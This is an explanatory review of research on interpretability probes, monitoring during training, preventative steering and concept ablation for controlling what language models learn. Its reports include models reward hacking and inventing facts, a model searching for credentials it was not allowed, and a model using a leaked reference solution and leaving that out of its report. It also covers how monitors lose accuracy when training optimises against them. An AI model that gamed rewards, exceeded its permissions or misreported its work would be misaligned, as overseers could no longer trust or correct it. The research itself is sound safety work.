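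They therefore recommend using probes to screen, with a lower threshold that catches more hacks but also raises more false alarms, and mixing in easier problems. They tried this advice in two other settings. In a medical chat task, the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. A simple probe penalty did nothing to stop this, but the recommended design cut it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by 1.2 points. In the other task, the model could gain reward by inventing facts in short biographies. The improved probe reduced this hacking by only 9 points, while a strong judge reading the text reduced it by 86.2 points. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the run.

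These results all come from one small model that answered without written reasoning. Larger models might behave differently, and Wong and colleagues expect that probes for them could be harder to train.

### What Anthropic has tracked in its own models

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, show that probes came into use in commercial training over about a year. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from autumn 2025, was the first for which Anthropic used tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic tried several more of these tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

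Anthropic introduced monitoring across training with Claude Mythos Preview in April. It periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and checked them for sparse autoencoder latents linked to reward hacking, deception, distress and similar concepts. It flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activation fell in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed the uninteresting ones, and staff read the most worrying.

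One flagged episode shows what activations can reveal beyond the text. Anthropic had asked the model to make a change that involved deleting files, but a bug left it without a tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution, so checking only the result would have revealed no problem. While the model was considering this solution, however, a latent for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally binding, and that this might spread to other behaviour through something like emergent misalignment.

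By June the coverage was much wider. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the company ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training. A probe for boredom flagged one transcript in which the model had found the reference solution in a code repository's history, used it, and left this out of its final report. This was useful to catch, but it also shows that a probe's name can be only a loose description of what triggers it. The card also reports that the model's awareness of being graded increased during training.

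The analysis in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is narrower. It covers transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, and all the activations come from one early version of the model. An analysis like this can help explain particular incidents, but it can't show how the model's internals changed over the run.

Even with full coverage, a high reading can be hard to interpret. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a latent for unsafe and risky code that was active while the model searched for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Reducing the latent made the model stick to ordinary methods. Increasing it also reduced the searching, because the model refused more often. High activation could come before either the bad action or a refusal. Anthropic also found that the effect of individual latents often changed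 during post-training, which made it hard to trace changes in behaviour to changes in how active a latent was. Wu and Tang's 0.99 doesn't rule this out, since a direction can stay the same while its effect on behaviour changes.

There is also a lot to read. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or word choice, according to a June 2026 post in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work.

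### Should a model earn reward for a clean reading?

In both the April and June cards, Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring had found, but never used the readings as a direct training signal. Many safety researchers would want every developer to follow this rule. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two well-known versions of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "The Most Forbidden Technique". On this view, developers should train only on the final output and keep the tools for looking inside the model as an independent check, so that they still have a way to find out if the training fails.

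Byrnes agrees with this for language models, unless interpretability becomes so thorough that no problematic thought could escape it, which Byrnes considers unlikely. The defence in the title is of a different design, loosely based on the human brain, that keeps beliefs and desires separate. The reward changes the desires without directly changing the beliefs that the detector reads. In a later correction, Byrnes concedes that even this system could learn to repeat bad behaviour that the detector happened to miss.

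Researchers who want to study the technique reply that all training optimises a proxy for what developers want. Rewarding outputs can also teach a model to look good instead of being good, and experiments can settle whether internals are a worse target. Some goals are also hard to specify from outputs alone, since two models may give the same honest answer, one because it is honest and the other because it has recognised a test. The independent check that critics want to protect is not yet very strong, because nobody has a sufficiently reliable lie detector for language models.

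The two sides disagree less than the slogan suggests, because even the defenders think some versions are riskier than others. If a developer trains against a fixed probe, a new probe fitted afterwards may still work. Refitting the probe throughout the run could be worse, because it might push the model away from any representation that a simple probe can read. The defenders are most hopeful about methods that influence which of several possible lessons a model learns from its data. If the model can do well without misbehaving, the intervention only has to favour that alternative, but if misbehaviour is the only way to do well, training works against the intervention for the whole run.

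The experiments on reward hacking support this last point. On Wong and colleagues' hardest problems, every unmonitored run ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set, where honest answers earned more reward. Phi's behaviour on easier problems in Wu and Tang's study fits the same pattern.

People also disagree about how hard it would be to use probes in frontier training. Some expect this to greatly disrupt systems that companies have heavily optimised. Others think adding a probe's score to the reward would take an engineer a few days, since the model computes the activations anyway.

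A developer who did train on one monitor could keep others out of training to check the result, but evidence from Wong and colleagues suggests that those other monitors may also become less accurate. In three runs, the accuracy of the language-model judge used in training fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%. Wong and colleagues caution that accuracy might have fallen less with stronger judges or better prompts.

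## How does preventative steering keep a model from learning a trait?

Preventative steering influences what a model learns from its data by adding a vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less in that direction to fit the data. The loss doesn't depend on a detector, so the method avoids the main objection to training on probe scores.

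### The procedure

Grant and colleagues followed Chen and colleagues' recipe for the trait "evil" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with about 7 billion weights:

1. Build the persona vector v from answers that the model gives under evil and helpful instructions. The researchers keep a pair of answers only if a judge model scores the evil one at least 50 out of 100 for evil and the helpful one less.
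2. Choose a layer and a strength, ε. The main experiments used the 20th of the model's 28 layers and a strength of 2.
3. Fine-tune with the vector in place. At every token, the training program replaces the layer's output h with h + εv. Only the LoRA matrices learn, and v stays fixed.
4. Remove v and use the model normally.

Preventative steering adds very little computation to training. A run of three passes through 4,681 examples took about 15 minutes on a single H100, a standard data-centre chip.

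The first step can fail if the model refuses to act out the trait. When instructed to be evil, the newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 refused in nearly all of its 1,000 answers, and the judge rated none of them evil. The resulting vector separated refusals from ordinary answers, and training with it did not protect the model. Grant and colleagues instead ran evil answers from another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, through Qwen3-4B and recorded its activations. Commercial models also refuse such requests, so their developers would probably need a similar workaround.

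### A one-number example

An invented example with a single number shows why adding a trait can stop a model from learning it. Let a be the model's own activation along the trait direction, and s the amount the trainer adds. The training data fit best when the total is 5, so the loss is

L = (a + s − 5)²

and a starts at 1. The gradient for a is 2(a + s − 5).

| Steering, s | Gradient at the start | a after training |
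|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | +4 | −1 |

Without steering, a rises to 5 and the model learns the trait. With s = 4, the total is already 5, so the gradient is zero and a stays at 1. With s = 6, the total starts at 7, so training lowers a to −1 to bring the total down to 5. The model keeps its value of a when the trainer removes s, so it has as much of the trait as it had before training if s was 4, and less if s was 6.

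In this example, a always ends at 5 − s, wherever it starts. If a model had already learned the trait, so that a was 5, training it again on the same data with s = 4 would bring a down to 1. Steering would not affect useful learning that was separate from the trait. For example, if the loss had a second term, (b − 3)², for some useful skill b, b would end at 3 whatever the value of s.

In a real model, the trainer adds the same vector at every token, including tokens unrelated to the trait, and the weights can also learn the trait through directions other than v.

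### A test on "evil" data

In one training example that Grant and colleagues used, a user asks how to help someone become more open to different perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting, isolation and humiliation. Qwen itself wrote the answers in the data set when told to be evil, and the data set includes only the most extreme ones.

The researchers compared steering with inoculation prompting, which adds a prompt asking for the unwanted trait during training and leaves it out afterwards. They drew the prompt for each example at random from a small bank. Changing ε adjusts the strength of steering, and changing the number of prompts in the bank adjusts the strength of inoculation prompting (a larger bank protects less), so a fair comparison needs a common scale.

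The scale was based on a harmless habit, writing in capital letters. Models were trained on a copy of the evil data with every answer in capitals, because a selective method should let a model learn the capitals but not the evil. With no defence, 99.4% of the model's letters were capitals. The smallest prompt bank that preserved at least half of that share had three prompts and gave 54.8%. The closest match for steering was ε = 2, which gave 50.8%.

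At these settings, the two methods worked about equally well on the original evil data. GPT-4.1-mini scored ten answers to each of 20 questions, and the average was 91.7 with no defence, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompting. On a milder version of the data, the scores were 34.3 with no defence, 1.3 with steering and 2.0 with inoculation prompting. Llama-3.3-70B often gave higher scores when it judged the same answers, but this did not significantly reverse any of the comparisons.

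The steered model's evil scores averaged 33.3 but varied widely, and about 30% of its answers still scored 50 or more. When asked how to handle conflicts between groups, it gave one ordinary answer that scored 0 and another that advised targeting the most vulnerable group first, which scored 90. At this strength, steering makes evil answers much rarer but does not prevent them.

With a random vector of the same length, the model kept 98% of its undefended score, and with a persona vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) it kept 95%. These results count against the explanation that the model learned to show the trait when the vector was present and to drop it otherwise, because any unusual vector should then have worked. Prompts with neutral instructions or random facts also did little, although some prompts asking for sycophancy did protect against evil.

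A steered model's behavior still depends partly on context. The experiments used the same system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, for training and testing. When Grant and colleagues tested with a different one, the steered model's evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points. Most of the evil that remained despite the steering was therefore tied to the training prompt, and an evaluator who tested with another prompt would overestimate how well the method worked.

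### Removing a trait the model already has

The methods differed much more when the model was already evil. Grant and colleagues took the undefended model, which scored 91.7, and trained it again on the same data. Compared with another round of undefended training, steering lowered the score by 61.0 points and inoculation prompting lowered it by 0.7.

Stronger steering produced a larger reduction, from 8.9 points at ε = 0.5 to 88.4 points at ε = 9. At every strength also tested on a fresh model, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the amount that steering prevented there. This matches the one-number example, where a ends at the same value wherever it starts.

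Inoculation prompting can remove some of an existing trait under easier conditions. When the model had learned the milder evil data and the researchers used one fixed prompt instead of a bank of prompts, the trait score fell by an average of 8.7 points from 34.3. Steering lowered it to 2.1. Prompting probably had a smaller effect because it works by making the data less surprising, and data the model has already learned are mostly unsurprising to it.

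Steering also reduced other traits that the model had already learned, except hallucination. The model's score for talking like a pirate fell from 87.9 to 12.9, and its score for writing in capitals fell from 97.8 to 25.1. A developer who discovers an unwanted trait late could therefore use steering to reduce it, though this would require training on data that show the trait.

### How steering changes the gradient

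To see how steering affects the learning signal, Grant and colleagues measured the gradient with respect to the activations at layer 20 before any training. They took the cosine similarity between v and the negative of the gradient, so a positive value means the data push towards evil.

On 200 training examples, the average was 0.0122 without a defence, 0.0023 with inoculation prompts and −0.0214 with steering. Inoculation prompts brought the push towards evil close to zero, and steering reversed it. A random vector of the same length did not reverse the push. The values are small because v is only one direction among thousands, but their signs fit the example. Along this direction, inoculation prompting resembles s = 4 and steering resembles s = 6.

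The activations then moved as the gradient suggests. During training with steering, the model's own projection onto the evil direction fell from −22.8 to −30.2 and settled there. Training without steering raised it to −16.8. Only the changes are meaningful, because zero has no special significance. The reversed push was strongest at the start and had mostly faded by the end, as the gradient in the example shrinks when *a* approaches its final value.

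Next they tested whether the direction of this push affects what the model learns. They left the forward pass alone and edited the gradients at every layer during one pass through the data:

| Training data | Change to the gradient along the evil direction | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | None | 90.0 |
| Evil | Always away from evil | 0.5 |
| Evil | Component deleted | 89.6 |
| Harmless | None | 0.0 |
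| Harmless | Always towards evil | 97.7 |

The same edits along a random direction had almost no effect, which shows that the direction matters. The experiment does not offer a practical alternative to steering, because forcing the gradient one way for longer wrecked the model.

Grant and colleagues call the reversal only part of the explanation. Deleting this component of the gradient while steering raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below 90, so most of the protection remained. Without steering, the model learned the trait well even with the component deleted, so the weights must be able to change in other ways that produce it. By squared size, less than 8% of the change that steering makes to the gradient lies along the evil direction. Nobody has yet explained what the rest contributes.

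### Does the vector explain the trait away?

According to a common account, the vector "explains away" the trait. The steered model already expects evil answers, so the data have less left to teach it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put this idea into mathematical form for training that rewards some answers over others. The best possible model π* under such a reward satisfies

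log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σᵢ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model, cᵢ measures how strongly the answer y shows concept i, β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and K depends only on the prompt x. If the training data favour sycophantic answers, one term in the sum represents sycophancy. Steering towards sycophancy makes such answers more likely under π₀ from the start. This cancels the term, so the weights no longer have to change to make the answers sycophantic.

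The same reasoning suggests that a trainer can strengthen a wanted trait by steering away from it. In the one-number example, s = −2 would raise a to 7.

Preventative steering can also work when a model is trained on preferences between answers rather than on example answers. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence and forced cheerfulness in 5% of the prompts used to train Llama-3.1-8B on preferences. Steering during this training substantially reduced the planted traits, as did inoculation prompting and subtracting a trait score from the reward.

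The loss measurements of Grant and colleagues fit this account less well. If a vector explains the trait away, it should lower the loss on evil data. Inoculation prompts lowered the average loss per token from 3.70 to 3.36, but steering at ε = 2 raised it to 3.97, about as much as a random vector did. The loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, yet protection kept improving well beyond that point, with the evil score falling from 63.3 at ε = 1 to 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9.

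The one-number example has the same pattern. The loss at the start is 16 without steering, 0 with s = 4 and 25 with s = 9, even though s = 9 gives the lowest final value of a, −4. The loss and the gradient are linked by the chain rule:

dL/dε = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ) · v

The loss along v is lowest where the total push along v, summed over the tokens, changes direction. "Explaining away" is therefore a reasonable description of weak steering. Stronger steering adds more of the trait than the data support, and training then pushes against the excess.

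### Other traits and models

Grant and colleagues repeated the evil experiment on three more models, using the capital-letters test to choose new strengths for each.

| Model | No defence | Steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 42.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.6 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 |

Inoculation prompting did far better on two of them. Part of the gap arose because the calibration was looser for the new models. On Llama, for example, the model learned 97% capitals with steering and 83% with inoculation prompting, so the steering was gentler. Raising ε to 9 lowered the evil scores on the three new models to between 12.7 and 23.1, still well above the scores from a single prompt on Qwen3-4B and Llama.

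Results also vary by trait. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering completely blocked pirate speech, answering in Spanish and writing in capitals. But even at ε = 9, it lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0, while inoculation prompting lowered it to 60.7. In Qwen3-4B, steering had almost no effect on hallucination.

Measuring the gradient beforehand can reveal some of these failures. For hallucination in Qwen3-4B, the average gradient already pointed away from the trait without steering, so steering had no gradient toward the trait to reverse. The gradient also correctly predicted that the evil vector would give some protection against sycophancy but that the sycophancy vector would do little against evil. The check is worth running because it takes only one forward and backward pass over a few hundred examples. However, it isn't reliable enough to replace testing the finished model. In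 Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector strongly reversed the gradient but barely protected the model.

### Learning 1,000 new facts

All the data in the evil experiments were bad, so a developer could have thrown them away. "Persona Vectors" also tests a more practical case, in which the data are worth learning but have an unwanted side effect. The experiment taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. To a model, a true statement it has never seen looks much like an invented one, so learning to state new facts can also make it more likely to make things up.

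Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the facts and rephrased each one as 20 short conversations for training. The researchers tested the trained model with a new wording of each question and measured hallucination separately. They compared preventative steering with steering the trained model away from hallucination as it generated answers. In both cases, they steered at every layer and increased the strength until hallucination returned to its original score of about 20.

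| Method | Strength | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | about 6% |
| Fine-tuning without steering | – | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then steering during generation | 2.0 | 37% |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |

Steering during generation acts on every answer, including correct answers about new facts, which may be why it does so much damage. It also lowered the model's general test scores, while preventative steering did not. Preventative steering was clearly the better choice here, but it still lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 percentage points, which could matter a lot to someone whose aim was to teach those facts.

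This success contrasts with the weak results on hallucination in Grant and colleagues' experiments, which differed in two ways. Their training data consisted of hallucinated answers, so the trait was the main thing to learn, while here it was a by-product of learning true facts. They also steered at only one layer. Either difference could explain the better result, and no experiment has tested them separately.

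### The cost of stronger steering

The capital-letters test shows more directly how steering interferes with useful learning. These are the results from Grant and colleagues for evil data written in capitals:

| Steering strength, ε | Evil score | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

Weak steering barely reduces the model's use of capitals, but the model still learns much of the evil trait. Once the strength reaches ε = 3, the model learns hardly any of the harmless capitals style. In the terms of the one-number example, b is not separate from a. Inoculation prompting has much the same problem, since a single prompt cut the evil score to 1.8 but also cut the use of capitals to 2.4%.

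This is a demanding test, because every example contained both the evil and the capitals. In real data, an unwanted trait might appear in only some examples, and steering might then interfere less with the rest. Still, a developer can't just increase the steering strength until the trait disappears. They would also have to measure how well the model learned what it was supposed to learn.

### Steering on harmless data

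A developer often won't know beforehand whether a data set will teach a bad trait, so it matters what steering does when the data wouldn't teach one. "Persona Vectors" tested this with correct medical answers and with answers that the model had written itself. Steering towards evil left the evil score at about zero. Steering towards sycophancy or hallucination lowered those scores from their normal levels to about zero. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed.

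These results are encouraging, but they also show that steering can push a trait below its normal level, as with s = 6 in the example. That is presumably welcome for hallucination, but for other traits the normal level may be the right one. When Grant and colleagues steered a model towards optimism while training it on optimistic answers, its optimism score fell from 77.7 before training to 67.5 afterwards.

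MMLU is also a narrow check, since a model can keep its general knowledge while its behaviour changes. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied whether steering affects a model's refusal of harmful requests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Within each series of runs, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points, and the answers stayed coherent.

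However, the vector had a bigger effect on refusals than on hallucination, the trait it was meant to control. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, steering towards hallucination cut the share of requests that succeeded from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama, from 72.3% to 4.4% on the smaller Qwen and from 91.2% to 6.3% on the larger one. Hallucination stayed at 70% or more in all three models.

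Some of the improvement on HarmBench may just be because steering prevented damage from the hallucination data, which seems to have badly weakened refusals when models trained on it without steering. Tang and colleagues did not test whether the steered models also refused more harmless requests, and refusing more requests of every kind would improve a HarmBench score.

Steering towards sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, the success rate of HarmBench attacks rose slightly, from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, fell. On the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench success rate ended where it started, but unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences could be noise. The large changes in refusals are less likely to be noise, and they did not show up in MMLU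 scores.

### Larger models and traits a prompt can't produce

Most of this evidence comes from models with 4 to 14 billion weights. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods in nine experiments, using models with up to 70 billion weights. Each data set taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. A method scored well if the model learned the wanted trait without the unwanted one.

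On average across the nine experiments, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs among the existing methods, ahead of concept ablation fine-tuning and a penalty for drifting from the original model on neutral text. Riché and colleagues' own method did better still, but the confidence intervals were wide, so its advantage may be small. It trains a LoRA adapter to show the unwanted trait, keeps that adapter attached and frozen while a second one learns the task, then discards the first. The idea is the same as in preventative steering, but with a small set of weights instead of a vector.

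Three of the experiments used traits that a prompt could not reliably bring out, so inoculation prompting should work poorly on them. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in those experiments, while preventative steering worked in two of the three. Steering reduced hate speech in a model that refused to write it on request, and it kept a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from learning a cipher that the model could not use beforehand. It did not suppress sycophancy in a model without chat training.

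The cipher result is the best sign so far that preventative steering can work at a larger scale. But none of these studies tested it on a frontier model, and the large differences between Qwen and Llama at similar sizes make it hard to predict how well it would work on one.

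## How does concept ablation fine-tuning change what a model learns?

Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes an unwanted concept from the model's activations so that training can't build on it. Preventative steering instead adds the unwanted trait during training, so the weights don't need to change to produce it. To use CAFT, a researcher first finds directions that represent the concept. The training program then projects those directions out of the residual stream on every training pass. After training, the researcher switches the projection off and runs the model normally.

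### The projection and its gradient

For a single direction u of length 1, the program replaces the residual stream h with

h′ = h − (h·u)u

If h = (5, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the projection h·u is 3, so the part of h along u is 3u = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it gives h′ = (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along u, since 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0.

The gradient loses the same component. If h moved any distance along u, the projection would subtract the whole movement, and h′ and the loss would stay the same. The gradient for h must therefore be zero along u. If g is the gradient for h′, the gradient for h is

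∂L/∂h = g − (g·u)u

For example, if g = (1, 2), then g·u = 2.2, and the backward pass sends the earlier layers (−0.32, 0.24), which is perpendicular to u.

The projection affects the weights on both sides of it, because a matrix's gradient combines its input with the gradient for its output. A matrix that writes to the stream just before the projection gets no gradient along u, so the loss doesn't directly train it to write more of the concept. A matrix that reads the stream just after the projection gets an input with no component along u, so it can't learn to respond to the concept there. But the projection removes only the chosen directions at the chosen layers. Later layers can write along u again, and the model may learn the same behaviour through other directions.

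In the one-number example from preventative steering, *a* starts at 1 and the data fit best at 5. Ablation holds the total at 0, so the gradient for *a* is 0, and *a* is still 1 when the projection is removed. If *a* were already 5, ablation would leave it there, whereas steering lowered it. The example suggests that CAFT can keep a model from learning a trait but is not a good way to remove one it already has.

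### Training data with two possible lessons

Ablation is easiest to understand when a good rule and a bad rule both fit the training data. Suppose that every professor in a data set is a man and every nurse is a woman. A model could learn to tell the professions apart by the work or just by gender, and its loss would be low either way. If the training program removes the gender directions from the model's activations, the model can only reach a low loss by learning about the work.

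In a separate workshop study, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by choosing sparse autoencoder latents that represented unwanted concepts and ablating them during fine-tuning. In a task with a spurious gender cue, this completely removed the model's reliance on the cue, and the model did well on data that differed from its training set.

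Their other task was "double multiple choice", in which the model had to learn to answer the intended questions and ignore others. Ablation produced the intended behaviour in 10 of 16 settings, though Casademunt and colleagues gave the count as 12 of 16 in another version of the abstract. *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, a version of the work from a second workshop, reports 13 successes in 17 cases across both tasks, far more than with randomly chosen ablations. Even on the higher counts, the method failed about a quarter of the time, although the researchers knew beforehand which cue they wanted the model to ignore.

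### Insecure code

Emergent misalignment is harder to prevent this way, because it isn't clear from a file of insecure code which concept to remove. CAFT's developers therefore first fine-tuned a model normally and compared its activations with those of the original. They found candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. People then interpreted the candidates and chose which to ablate in a new training run.

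*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for a coding model with 32 billion weights. Writing insecure code counts as the wanted skill here, so a higher score in the last column is better.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
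| CAFT with PCA directions | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with sparse autoencoder latents | 2.4% | 87.3% |

The original model already wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time, so CAFT with PCA kept about 83% of the increase from ordinary fine-tuning. The sparse autoencoder version kept about 88% but left more than half of the misalignment. The tenfold reduction in misalignment that CAFT is known for therefore comes from the PCA version. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the reduction was about sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B, the other model CAFT's developers tested.

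Having a person interpret the directions before ablating them matters a great deal. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that when CAFT's developers ablated the leading PCA directions without interpreting them, both the misalignment and the intended skill disappeared.

### Is it the activations or the gradient?

CAFT changes the activations in the forward pass, which changes what the model needs to learn, much as preventative steering does. It also blocks the gradient along the chosen directions. CAFT's developers tested each effect separately on their two models, using the PCA directions.

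To test the effect of the changed activations alone, the researchers subtracted the projection onto the concept direction u as usual, but had the backward pass treat the subtracted amount as a constant. The activations were the same as in concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), but the gradient kept its component along u. This version worked nearly as well as full CAFT on one model but didn't reduce misalignment at all on the other. On that second model, removing only the gradient's component along u, while leaving the activations unchanged, recovered most of CAFT's benefit. The researchers could not explain why the activation change mattered more in one model and the gradient change mattered more in the other.

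One possible explanation is that zero means something different in each model. To see how this could work, suppose we change the one-number example so that the program subtracts a's current value as a constant. The total is then always 0, but the gradient still reaches a.

- If a starts at 1 and the data fit best at 5, the total of 0 is too low. The gradient is −10, so training keeps raising a, and the model learns the trait once the subtraction stops.
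- If a starts at −8 and the data fit best at −2, the total of 0 is too high. The gradient is +4, so training lowers a, just as strong preventative steering would.

Ordinary training would have raised *a* in both cases. Removing the direction alone makes *a* rise more in the first case and prevents the rise in the second. Full CAFT leaves *a* unchanged in both cases because it also blocks the gradient.

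The second case can occur in real models. In the Qwen model that Grant and colleagues steered, the average projection onto the evil direction was well below zero even after ordinary training on evil data, so setting it to zero would have pushed the activations towards evil. CAFT's two test models may differ in this way, but that is still a guess. CAFT's developers regard zero as an arbitrary choice, since fixing the component at any constant, such as its average, would also block the gradient. But the choice of constant could make a large difference to the forward pass.

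Pushing activations well away from a trait during training can also backfire. Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while subtracting a misalignment vector from its activations. The share of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs, while subtracting a random vector left it at or below the usual level. This is the reverse of preventative steering, and the weights compensated for the subtracted vector. Ablation differs from steering away from a trait because it fixes the component at one value and blocks its gradient.

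### Which directions does each method need?

Blocking the gradient along a direction is useful only if training would have used that direction. CAFT's developers see this as a possible limitation, which is why they compare the model before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run. Preventative steering may be less demanding, because several vectors might produce similar misalignment and any of them might work, even those that training would never have found.

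Nadaf tested whether a researcher could choose directions to ablate before any misaligned model exists. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. Because the words of the response were identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted up to four directions from these differences at each of three layers, then projected them out while fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice. With several directions, the formula becomes

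h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others.

Removing the directions during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0% over three training runs, while removing the same number of random directions left them at 27.5%. A second pass through the data did not bring the misalignment back. When Nadaf instead projected the directions out of an already misaligned model as it wrote its answers, misalignment fell only from 27.9% to 17.7%.

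This result shows that finding useful directions to ablate doesn't always require a misaligned model. But when Nadaf instead removed the same directions from the gradients of the weights, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without this filter. The filter restricted the updates to certain weight matrices, whereas the gradient test by CAFT's developers changed the gradient that passed through the activations to all the earlier layers.

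Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also filtered weight gradients, and in their experiments it worked very well. They took their directions from a completed fine-tuning run:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each matrix that LoRA changed, find the input direction v and output direction u that account for the largest part of the change.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again from the original model.
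4. At each step, replace the weight gradient G with G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ, which removes that one pattern and leaves the rest.

On the insecure-code task, this removed all the measured misalignment. The model wrote insecure code 86.2% of the time after two passes through the data and 92.3% after three. With enough training, it therefore beat both versions of CAFT on both misalignment and the rate of insecure code. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used a direction from labelled activations in the same kind of filter, misalignment was 0.6% after one pass but rose to 3.3% after two.

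One filter may have worked and the other failed because their directions came from different sources. Nadaf took directions from a model's activations before fine-tuning, and they overlapped little with the weight changes from training. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took theirs from the weight changes themselves. This fits the view that blocking a gradient requires knowing what training would have changed, though the two studies also used different models and data.

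Directions found with one data set may not transfer to another. Drake and Eberstadt compared misalignment directions from four data sets and found that most overlapped only weakly. After a model was trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found with that data cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, but removing the direction found with insecure code did not help.

### Removing something the task needs

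In Nadaf's experiment, the model also stopped giving the risky financial advice it had been trained to give, and its score on this narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Giving reckless advice may be part of the persona that the projection blocked, in which case no method could remove one and keep the other. Nadaf also scored the narrow task and broad misalignment on the same alignment scale, so a method that made every answer more aligned would lower both scores. The experiment shows that ablation can block what a harmful data set teaches, but not that it can separate a bad persona from a useful skill.

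Drake and Eberstadt offer better evidence of separation. They removed a single misalignment direction while fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, but only to 4.4% when they removed a random direction instead. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, compared with 10.4% with the random direction. This was one training run, and the rates are low enough that a few answers could change them noticeably.

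Choosing the wrong concepts to ablate can make a model's predictions worse. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a test on ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, in a task about patient mortality. The paper reports that blocking latents linked to artefacts in the data improved predictions, while blocking the same number linked to mortality made them worse.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that ablating even the right concept can remove too much, because the original model may use that concept for legitimate parts of the task. Filtering the weight gradient leaves the concept available and only prevents the model from relying on it more. Their results support this on insecure code, but less clearly elsewhere. On bad medical advice, filtering gradients reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5%, while ablating activations reduced it only to 1.3%. But the ablated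 model followed the training task more closely than a model with ordinary fine-tuning did.

### The work each model requires

As Nadaf points out, CAFT's developers also found that adding 100 harmless examples to the training data reduced misalignment as much as ablation did. CAFT is therefore most useful when a developer can't change the data or doesn't know what to add.

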